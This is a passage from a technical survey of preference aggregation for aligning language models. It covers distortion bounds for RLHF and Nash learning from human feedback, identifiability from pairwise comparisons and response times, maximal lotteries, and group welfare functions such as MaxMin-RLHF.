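Even when β is known and the same for everyone, pooled labels do not determine average utility. Invented numbers for the chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrate this. For a fifth of students, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant is worth 1 and one that omits it is worth 0. For the rest, the answer that mentions the grant is worth 0 and the one that omits it is worth 0.1 because it is shorter. The first group chooses the answer that mentions the grant 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time, so the labels split almost exactly 50–50. However, the average utility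 is 0.20 for the answer that mentions the grant and 0.08 for the one that omits it.

If the groups' tastes were reversed, with a fifth strongly preferring the shorter answer, the labels would again split evenly, but the shorter answer would be the better one. Collecting more labels would therefore not help identify the better answer. If the group that needs the mention shrinks to 18%, the mention loses the pooled vote by 49% to 51%, even though its average welfare is still higher, at 0.18 against 0.08.

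The shape of the logistic curve causes this. The first group's utility gap is ten times the second group's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the gap, the pooled share would give the average gap directly. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the relationship isn't linear, two populations can produce the same shares but differ in average utility.

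Developers do not need absolute units of utility to train a model, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing λ by that constant. In the linear case, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover average utility only up to a positive multiple.

### Distortion without a KL limit

If labels cannot identify the best response, a developer can still estimate how much welfare a wrong choice might lose. Distortion measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the rule might deliver only half the best achievable average.

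For rules that see only rankings, the classic results are bleak. Borda's rule has infinite distortion, as does every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that noisy choices improve matters considerably. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the supply of labels is unlimited. If each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

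(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because their slips were the only evidence of intensity.

The proof extends the Pell Grant example. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. A fifth of students value one special answer at 1 and the other 99 at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair splits about evenly, so a rule can do no better than pick at random, which selects the special answer 1% of the time. The average value is about 0.08, whereas always picking the special answer would give 0.20. With more answers and a weaker majority preference, the ratio between these averages approaches the bound.

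To show what rules can guarantee, Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve has a slope of ¼ at zero and flattens from there. Let ℓ be its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1, which is (σ(β) − ½)/β, or about 0.099 at β = 5. Writing U for average utility, they prove that for any two responses

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β × (¼ U(x) − ℓ U(y))

and that a matching lower bound holds with the two slopes swapped. Because each side of the line is a weighted sum of utilities, averaging over people gives average utilities, which the curve itself does not allow.

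Suppose x at least ties with y. The left side is then zero or more, so U(x) must be at least 4ℓ times U(y), or 39% of U(y) at β = 5. A Condorcet winner at least ties with the response that has the highest average utility, so its own average utility is at least 39% of the highest. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains toward a policy that no alternative beats on average, has the same guarantee whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. NLHF's distortion equals the lower bound, roughly β/2 for large β, so no rule can do better in the worst case.

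A Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head, so the proof for Borda needs the straight-line bounds twice and the factor gets squared:

| Rule | Distortion at β = 5, no KL limit | Growth for large β |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per person | At least 2.5 | β/2 |
| NLHF | 2.5 | β/2 |
| Borda, and so RLHF with free scores | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 | Between β and order β² |

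Asking each person for more comparisons does not automatically help. The lower bound still applies to any rule that gives a response at most an equal share of the probability when that response loses a majority vote against every other response. Borda and NLHF are both such rules.

The size of β for real annotators is an empirical question. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is ln 99, about 4.6, and the best guarantee is 2.34. They call this quite reasonable. If people make that mistake 0.1% of the time, the best guarantee rises to about 3.5.

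The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to every utility in the Pell Grant example raises the two averages to 1.20 and 1.08, which cuts the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1 even though nobody's gains or losses have changed. Distortion therefore requires a common zero, which ranking responses by average utility does not. This makes distortion values better for comparing rules than for measuring how much harm a rule does.

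### RLHF under a KL limit

A trained policy also has to stay near the reference policy, so Gölz and colleagues compare it with the best policy within the same KL distance. Under any such limit, the distortion of NLHF is still at most about β/2, whereas that of RLHF can grow exponentially in β.

For example, suppose β = 5 and a model produces two drafts equally often. Most of the comparison data pair one of the drafts with an expert's answer, which the model almost never produces. Of the annotators, 97% value the expert's answer at 1, the first draft at 0.2 and the second at 0. The other 3% value the second draft at 1 and the other two answers at 0. The first draft has an average value of 0.194 and the second 0.03, and annotators prefer the first draft to the second 71% of the time.

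Against the expert, however, the first draft wins 3.2% of comparisons and the second wins 3.6%, because of its few enthusiasts. If the expert's answer appears about 150 times as often as either draft, these comparisons dominate the Borda scores and the second draft gets the higher reward. The reference policy gives the expert's answer almost no probability, so strong optimization cannot make the model write like the expert. It can, however, make the model give the second draft nearly every time, which delivers less than a sixth of the utility of the first. As β grows, an exponentially smaller group of enthusiasts is enough to cause the same mistake.

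RLHF does even worse if the developer chooses which responses to pair instead of drawing both independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion then has no limit at any given β. Concentrating labels on particular pairs to save money therefore risks lowering average utility as well as changing the winner.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one, which left open what happens when the comparison data and the reference policy match. Oko and colleagues find that the distortion is then of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they don't match, the distortion grows roughly as β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, in what the paper calls a representative regime of KL strength. B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability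 in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. A thousandfold mismatch gives a B of about 7, and a millionfold mismatch gives about 14.

The two papers make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while the reply measures the loss by the size of the mismatch. The reply also analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards, keeping them within fixed limits. Both results can be true because the example with the expert's answer needs a response that is common in the data and almost absent from the model.

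The reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, which is reassuring for developers who sample comparisons from the reference policy. But the result holds only up to a constant factor, which can matter a lot at realistic values of β. A distortion of 2.5 guarantees 40% of the best average utility, while a distortion of 7.5 guarantees 13%. Many datasets also contain answers from other models or from people, so a developer should measure the mismatch before relying on the result.

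### Asking each person for more

The simplest remedy is to record what type of person gave each label. In the Pell Grant example, the developer could fit students who need aid separately from the rest. Students who need aid choose the mention 99.3% of the time and the rest choose it 38% of the time, which at β = 5 corresponds to utility gaps of 1 and −0.1. Weighting these gaps by group size gives the correct average, 0.12 in favour of the mention.

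This assumes that the recorded types capture the differences that matter, that people within a type agree, that the types are equally consistent, and that the developer knows each type's share of the population. Echenique and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Shirali and colleagues that, without such information, methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO, face a conflict between reaching the right answer with unlimited data and learning efficiently from limited data.

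Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict all of this. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that each person's vector of weights has length 1, and that the developer can construct comparisons with any combination of feature differences. Their main analysis also assumes that people answer without error.

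Suppose the features are warmth and brevity. The possible directions form a circle, and a person says yes to exactly half of them. The middle of that half-circle is the person's own type. Each person answers about only one random direction, but averaging over many people still gives the average type:

average type = (1/c) × average over directions q of (share saying yes to q) × q

Here c depends only on the number of features and is 1/π when there are two. The formula works because each person's half-circle contributes an arrow of the same length.

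The requirement of length 1 therefore fixes in advance how different people's preferences are weighed against each other. Someone who cares little about warmth must care more about brevity, and a person who cares only mildly about everything counts as much as someone who cares intensely. Changing the scale of a feature also changes what "length 1" means. The result is useful for developers who accept this equal weighting, but it does not recover the raw average utility that Gölz and colleagues show to be unattainable.

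One comparison per person is also not enough to measure how unequally a response affects people. Suppose half the population has one type and the other half has exactly the opposite type. Every question then splits 50–50, whatever the two types are, and every response has an average utility of zero. Some responses please one half and upset the other, while others leave both halves unmoved, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which are which. This matters for any welfare function that takes inequality into account.

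Asking each person for two comparisons solves this. If people who choose the warm answer once nearly always choose it again on a different prompt, the population is divided over warmth, whereas if their second choice is unrelated to the first, the disagreement is about something else. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons identify the entire distribution of types, not just its spread, and that this result extends to noisy answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Chidambaram and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion for linear utilities with Bradley–Terry choices. The developer has to keep each person's two answers linked, but anonymous datasets usually don't preserve that link.

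Ge and colleagues also consider asking each person one graded question, whether they *strongly* prefer one response to another. The answers also identify the whole distribution, for almost any threshold of "strongly", provided that everyone uses the same threshold and the developer controls both the size and the direction of the difference between responses. Surveys often ask such questions, but respondents may use different thresholds.

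Developers can also ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But when asked for the best of the three, these annotators never pick y, whereas annotators split equally among all six rankings would pick each response a third of the time. A developer who had only pairwise comparisons would not know that y was everyone's second choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-three questions identify essentially everything in a model with hidden utilities, under suitable structural conditions.

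### Using response times

People usually decide faster when they care more. Echenique and colleagues build on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices in psychology. In this model, evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts toward the better response at speed v, the person's utility gap between the two responses. The person chooses when the evidence reaches +b or −b, where b represents caution. The choices alone, without their timing, follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

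In the Pell Grant example, b is 2.5. Students who need the grant take 2.5 units of time on average, and the nearly indifferent majority takes 6.1. The labels still split 50–50, but votes for the mention take 4.7 units on average and votes against it take 6.1, so the side with more at stake votes faster.

The method turns each label into +w(t) or −w(t), depending on which response the person chose. The weight w depends on the response time t and on b. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight for which the expected value of the signed weight equals the person's utility gap. Because this expected value is linear in the utility gap, unlike the probability of a choice, averaging the signed weights gives the population's average gap, however preferences vary. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, even if each anonymous annotator answers only once.

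The developer does not know b but can estimate it from the fastest responses, because a short distance to the boundary makes very quick decisions more common. For a large number s,

b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−st)) / √(2s)

and comparing the result at two values of s removes most of the remaining error. This estimate converges more slowly than the rest of the method.

In simulations that followed the model, the response-time method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the Bradley–Terry fit's error levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested the methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate fits for each person, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The response-time method scored 0.998, and using choices alone scored about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement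 is consistent but small, and people in this task compared two numbers rather than two long texts.

Reading time is a serious complication for language models, since an annotator may take a minute over a pair because one response is long. The appendix discusses adjustments for time not spent deciding. The shared b is harder to defend. It is again an interpersonal comparison, since it assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Annotators who hurry because they are paid per label would appear to have strong preferences on every pair. Echenique and colleagues say that recording response times costs almost nothing, and they are right, but a developer should test them against repeated judgments by the same people before relying on them.

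### An estimate for one pipeline

Distortion measures the welfare loss for the worst possible population, but a developer can also estimate the loss for the actual one. A panel judges the same few pairs of responses to a sample of contested prompts several times, with enough time between rounds that people don't just remember their answers. Assuming everyone shares the same β, the developer can estimate each person's utility gaps from how consistently they choose. The developer then averages these estimates across people and compares the trained policy with the policy that has the highest average utility at the same KL distance from the reference policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) computes this benchmark with the usual exponential formula, using average utility as the reward and adjusting λ until the KL distance matches.

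With equal starting odds and λ = 0.1, training on the reward model fitted to the five annotators' rankings produces a policy that favours A over B by about 21 to 1. In case 1, this is also the best policy at that distance, so training loses no welfare. In case 2, average welfare is 0.32 under the trained policy and 0.78, about 2.4 times as much, under the benchmark, which favours B by 21 to 1.

The developer should repeat the calculation after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over all three responses. A then leads by 0.70 to 0.60 in case 1, and B leads by 0.60 to 0.46 in case 2, so rescaling does not change which response is better in either case. When the winner stays the same, people who disagree about how to compare one person's gain with another's loss can still agree on the response. If the winner changes, more data of the same kind will not determine which response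 is better, and the developer has to choose a comparison and defend it.

A small loss in average utility can also hide large individual losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual welfare for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language model responses. Some people ended up worse off under RLHF, as did some under the policy that maximised average utility.

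## Training toward a policy that no alternative beats

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent majorities that form a cycle, and its ranking depends on which other responses the developer sampled. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the developer instead trains the policy on predicted win rates between pairs of responses, aiming for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Voting theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery.

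### The lottery as a game

Suppose 45% of annotators rank three responses a over b over c, 30% rank them b over c over a, and 25% rank them c over a over b. Then 70% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The margins (winning share minus losing share) are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

Now imagine two players who each pick a response without seeing the other's pick. The player whose response loses pays the other the margin. No single pick is safe, because every response loses to another one. But a player who picks a half the time, b 10% of the time and c 40% of the time breaks even against anything:

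- Against a: 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0
- Against b: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0
- Against c: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0

A rival who randomizes among the responses also averages zero. If both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing, so it is a Nash equilibrium. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. So c, the only response that beats a, gets 40% even though it has the lowest Borda score (0.40, against 0.525 for b and 0.575 for a).

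John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a mixture exists. In 1965 Germain Kreweras proposed a version that ignores the size of the margins and would give each of the three responses a third. Peter Fishburn proposed the version with margins in 1984. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea to machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner".

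The strongest theoretical argument for the rule comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They impose two conditions:

- Population-consistency: if a lottery is acceptable for each of two groups of annotators, it is acceptable for the two groups pooled.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of a response, which everyone ranks next to each other, leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. The variants share the original's probability as they would if they were the only options.

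No deterministic rule meets both requirements, and maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that does, given some technical conditions. Population-consistency holds because pooling two groups adds their margins, so a lottery that at least breaks even in each group also does so in the combined group. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof from population shares to finite numbers of voters and notes that the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

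Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that the rule is independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. Removing a response that the lottery never uses doesn't change the lottery, but removing c from the cycle raises a's probability from 50% to 100%, even though nobody's preference between a and b has changed.

### From the game to a language model

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The developer can start from a language model prompted to pick the better of two texts, then fine-tune it on human comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often the developer sampled that pair, but with limited data it will be less accurate for rare kinds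 of response.

The players in the game are now two policies, π and π′, and each pays for its distance from the reference policy. The payoff to π is

P(π ≻ π′) − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the share of people who prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without the KL terms the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, as long as annotators who are indifferent choose at random. With the KL terms, there is exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

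π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by a response's win rate against the trained policy. That win rate is a Borda score in which the competing responses are drawn from the policy instead of the dataset. In the example with five annotators, the balanced answer (A) had a higher Borda score than the one-sided answer (B) because all five preferred A to a refusal (C). Those wins add little to A's win rate once the policy rarely refuses. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, the equilibrium at λ = 0.1 gives B 64% of the time, A 31% and C 5%. At λ = 0.01, it gives B more than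 99.9% of the time.

The same λ produces stronger optimization in RLHF than in NLHF. For a 60–40 split between two equally likely responses, λ = 0.1 produces odds of 58 to 1 under RLHF and 2.7 to 1 under NLHF. When a split is close to even, NLHF needs a λ about a quarter as large to match RLHF.

### Nash-MD and its successors

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm they call Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent). Each round, with step size η, goes as follows:

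1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηλ) × π_ref(y)^(ηλ).
2. Compute each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Set the new policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_mix)).
4. Lower η and repeat.

The cycle shows why an algorithm might need to mix in the reference policy. Suppose a policy trains only against itself, with no KL penalty. Response c gains probability when response a is more than five times as common as b, b gains when c is more than 0.8 times as common as a, and a gains when b is more than a quarter as common as c. The policy can therefore circle the equilibrium without settling. Its average over all rounds still converges, but using that average would require storing every past model.

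With Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges. After T rounds, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak in practice, because at the λ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for language models, it allows a distance of about 12.5 even after 10,000 rounds. It also assumes exact win rates and full control over every response's probability. In the neural-network version, the developer samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture. A gradient step then makes the policy's response more likely if its predicted chance of beating the other exceeds one half by more than a KL penalty.

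Other methods drop the mixture and use self-play. SPO, introduced by Gokul Swamy and colleagues in 2024, samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each one by its average win rate against the others. SPPO, from Yue Wu and colleagues, fits the change in each response's log-probability to its win rate minus one half. Direct Nash optimization, from Corby Rosset and colleagues, sorts each round's samples into pairs of winners and losers and trains on them with a loss like DPO's. These methods are easier to run, but the standard guarantee for such updates covers the average of the policies across rounds, not the final policy.

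In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied self-play with a KL penalty. They could prove that the last policy converges only if the penalty is strong enough. To address this, they added a second penalty for moving away from the previous stage's policy, which stabilizes each stage without changing the final target. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous policy with a moving average of the model's past weights. Both responses being compared come from the current policy, so the developer doesn't have to sample from a mixture.

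### Experiments

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, using T5X models that are small and old by current standards. The preference model agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps, varying the reference policy's weight in the opponent. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

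| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Mixing in a little of the reference policy seems to help, but mixing in a lot clearly hurts. The dip at a weight of 0.25 is larger than the sampling error of about 2 points, so something besides the weight probably affects the results, such as chance differences between training runs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

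The choice of judge also made a large difference. When Munos and colleagues scored the policies with the preference model used in training, minus the KL penalty, self-play beat RLHF 74% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 49% of the time. The KL penalty may explain some of the gap, but a gap would also be expected if the policy had learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the voting properties. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from known populations. For the profile of the five annotators, RLHF gave the colour for A almost every time, and SPO gave the colour for B. When only those two colours were available, both methods gave the colour for B. In a symmetric cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF converged on one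 of them. This confirms that the theory can hold for a neural network, at least with one prompt and only three answers.

Tiapkin and colleagues used a more realistic setup, with Gemma 3 4B as the policy, a 2-billion-parameter model as the training judge and a 27-billion-parameter model as the final judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO, a self-play method, and 53.4% against an online version of DPO, each give or take 1.7 points. The lead over DPO is real but small, even though DPO isn't designed to find the equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours, mostly because sampling from the mixture is slow.

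### When one response takes everything

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied and the KL penalty shrinks to zero, NLHF gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, it randomizes among at least three responses. A cycle among some responses doesn't always lead to randomizing. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy always gives the fourth.

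They present mixed equilibria as a way to preserve minority preferences, and prove that a Condorcet winner becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of responses grows. The proof relies on the same random-ranking models as their result on cycles. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with more structured preferences, in which 15 voters have a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three options and still 59% with 50. They also cite evidence that real political elections usually have a Condorcet winner.

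B is the Condorcet winner among the five annotators, so NLHF always produces B, even though two of them rank it last. Even when NLHF mixes responses, the mixture doesn't follow the size of each group. In the 45–30–25 cycle, the 30% whose favourite is b see it 10% of the time, while the 25% whose favourite is c see it 40% of the time. NLHF applies majority rule, and a developer who wants to protect minorities needs a different rule. NLHF's worst-case welfare guarantee is the best available from single comparisons, but it still depends on annotators' mistakes to reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another.

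Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, a cycle, it does move smoothly while the RLHF solution jumps. But the equilibrium can jump too. If c's lead over a in the 45–30–25 cycle shrinks toward zero, the lottery approaches 56% for a and 44% for c, then jumps to 100% for a as soon as a majority prefers a to c. Sampling error alone can cause such a jump. With 100 judgments of this pair and a true share of 55% for c, a would appear to win about 13% of the time. A KL penalty smooths out the jump but moves the policy away from the lottery.

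### Near-copies and inconsistent answers

Exact variants cause no trouble. When all five annotators ranked a second one-sided answer just below B, the Borda winner changed from A to B, but the maximal lottery gives B everything with or without the copy. The guarantee covers only variants that every annotator ranks next to each other, however. Suppose the developer adds B′, a slightly softer version of B:

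| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, C, B′, B |
| One | B′, B, A, C |
| One | B, B′, A, C |
| One | B, A, B′, C |

B′ now beats B, B beats A and A beats B′, all by 3 to 2. The lottery gives each of these three a probability of one third, so A rises from 0% to 33%, even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C, and only one person puts another response between B and its near-copy. A shift this large requires B and B′ to have noticeably different results against A, which one person in a panel of five is enough to cause. In a large population that barely distinguishes the two versions, the shift would be small.

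The other awkward consequence is that two users who ask the same question can get different answers. Brandl and colleagues think people accept lotteries more readily for decisions a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch, than for electing a president. A chatbot answers the same question many times, but each user may ask it only once. Varying the answer seems harmless for matters of taste but hard to defend for medical advice. The mixture is also easy to lose after training. If an application always outputs the most likely answer, every user in the cycle example gets a, although 55% of annotators prefer c to a.

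### Cost and convergence

An audit of contested prompts can show whether NLHF would change anything. If the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are usually the same, RLHF aims at the same response as NLHF and costs less. If they differ and the developer wants majorities to decide, fitting an ordinary reward model to majority labels will usually be enough. NLHF is more likely to be worth the extra money when cycles are common, when near-copies change the majority-label method's results, or when new rounds of sampling keep changing the reward model's ranking. Besides producing slow mixtures, NLHF needs more model calls. Scoring eight samples takes eight calls to a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 calls to a preference model. A developer who prefers compromises like A shouldn't use NLHF, even if it costs no more than RLHF.

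A developer also needs to know whether training has reached the equilibrium. The policy's win rate against itself doesn't help, because it is always 50%. A policy can also have a high win rate against the starting model without being at the equilibrium. For example, the policy that Munos and colleagues trained only against the reference policy beat it 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF policy 85% of the time.

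The standard measure is exploitability, which is one half minus the policy's payoff against its strongest rival. It is zero at the equilibrium. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that always gives response a in the cycle has an exploitability of 0.05, because c beats it 55% to 45%. Tiapkin and colleagues tracked exploitability in a synthetic game, where it rose and fell during training for every method except Nash Prox. For a language model, nobody can search all rivals, but the developer can freeze the policy and train a challenger against it with the same KL penalty. If the challenger's payoff exceeds one half, the policy has not converged. If the challenger fails to win, that doesn't prove the policy has converged, because the challenger may be badly trained.

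The equilibrium formula offers a cheaper check. For any one prompt, the quantity

P(y ≻ π) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

must be the same for every response. At λ = 0.1, it is 0.47 for A, B and C in the five-annotator equilibrium. The developer can sample a dozen or so responses per prompt, compare them with the preference model and see how much the quantity varies. Comparing saved versions of the policy with each other helps too, because a later version that loses to an earlier one suggests the policy is circling. All of these checks take the preference model's predictions as correct, so the developer still needs fresh human comparisons to find out whether people prefer the result.

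## Choosing a welfare function across groups

Nash learning follows majorities, so a minority can lose on every prompt. A developer who wants to weigh people's interests differently can estimate a separate reward for each group and combine the rewards with a welfare function. This is a formula that turns the groups' utilities into one measure of how well the population does.

### The average, the minimum and Nash welfare

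Suppose the five annotators stand for a whole population. The two who prefer the balanced answer (A) represent 40% of people, and the three who prefer the one-sided answer (B) represent 60%. This time their utilities are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% group | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% group | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| **Minimum** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **Nash welfare** | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The utilitarian average weights each group by its size and favours B. The minimum counts only the worst-off group and favours A. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities, with group sizes as exponents (0.6^0.4 × 0.5^0.6 for A), and also favours A.

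All three belong to the power-mean family:

W = (Σ w_g × u_g^p)^(1/p), summed over groups g, with p at most 1

Here w_g is a group's share of the population and u_g is its utility, which must be positive. Setting p to 1 gives the average, letting p approach 0 gives Nash welfare, and letting it fall toward minus infinity gives the minimum. In the example, A wins when p is below about 0.34. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) cites earlier work that derives this family from axioms such as monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance.

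A model can also give A to some users and B to others. If it gives A with probability q, the smaller group's expected utility is 0.2 + 0.4q and the larger group's is 0.9 − 0.4q. The average is highest at q = 0, Nash welfare at q = 0.6 and the minimum at q = 0.875, where both groups get 0.55. These values of q come from applying the welfare function to the groups' expected utilities. If the developer instead combines the groups' rewards for each response and trains on the result, strong optimization makes the model give A every time under both Nash welfare and the minimum.

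### The arguments for each function

Harsanyi's theorem is the main formal argument for a weighted sum. It assumes that society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The minimum violates these axioms because it ranks the mixture at q = 0.875 above both A alone and B alone, and someone who maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond defended such preferences in 1967, arguing that a lottery gives everyone a fair chance. His argument seems stronger for a chatbot than for a one-off decision, because over thousands of conversations both groups actually receive some of the answers they want.

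The argument for maximizing the minimum is that the people who have least have the strongest claim to an improvement. But the minimum gives no weight to anyone else's welfare, so a policy that gives both groups 0.21 ranks above one that gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Nash welfare is less extreme. For two groups of equal size, a small change increases Nash welfare if one group's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss, so the same absolute gain counts for more when a group has little.

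### Putting group rewards on one scale

Before applying any of these functions, the developer has to:

1. Define the groups, using recorded traits such as country or by clustering annotators who label alike.
2. Fit a reward for each group.
3. Choose a zero and a unit for each group's reward.

Comparisons don't determine the zero, and they reveal the unit only under the assumptions about annotators' consistency discussed earlier. Each function is sensitive to different mistakes:

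| Change to the utilities | Average | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant for every group | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Add a constant for one group | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply one group's utilities by a positive number | Can change | Can change | Same ranking |

Adding 1 to every utility in the example gives B the higher Nash welfare, 1.58 to 1.54. Doubling the smaller group's utilities gives A the higher average, and subtracting 0.4 from the larger group's utilities gives B the higher minimum.

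Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Xiong and Singh instead assume that every reward has the same average under a chosen base policy, which can also change which option is favoured. If the base policy gives A and B equally often and the developer sets both groups' averages to 0.5, the smaller group's utilities become 0.7 and 0.3 and the larger group's become 0.3 and 0.7. Nash welfare now favours B, and the minimum ranks A and B equally. The adjustment removes the larger group's advantage under the base policy.

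### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the minimum without being told who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and proceeds as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's labels.
2. Refit each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
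3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy.
4. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the KL penalty, and return to step 3.

In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test is better evidence about whether training neglects a minority than about how it settles conflicts between groups.

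The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. A single reward model trained on pooled labels predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the first group was ten times larger. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare them with the original model. Each cell shows the win rates as judged by the first and second groups' preferences:

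| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The second group's losses in the last column are consistent across all three pairs. But the paper describes an even split of users for the clustering, so the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF is with the middle column. Its advantage there is mostly 1 to 3 points, which is smaller than the standard error of a win rate on 50 test prompts, about 7 points.

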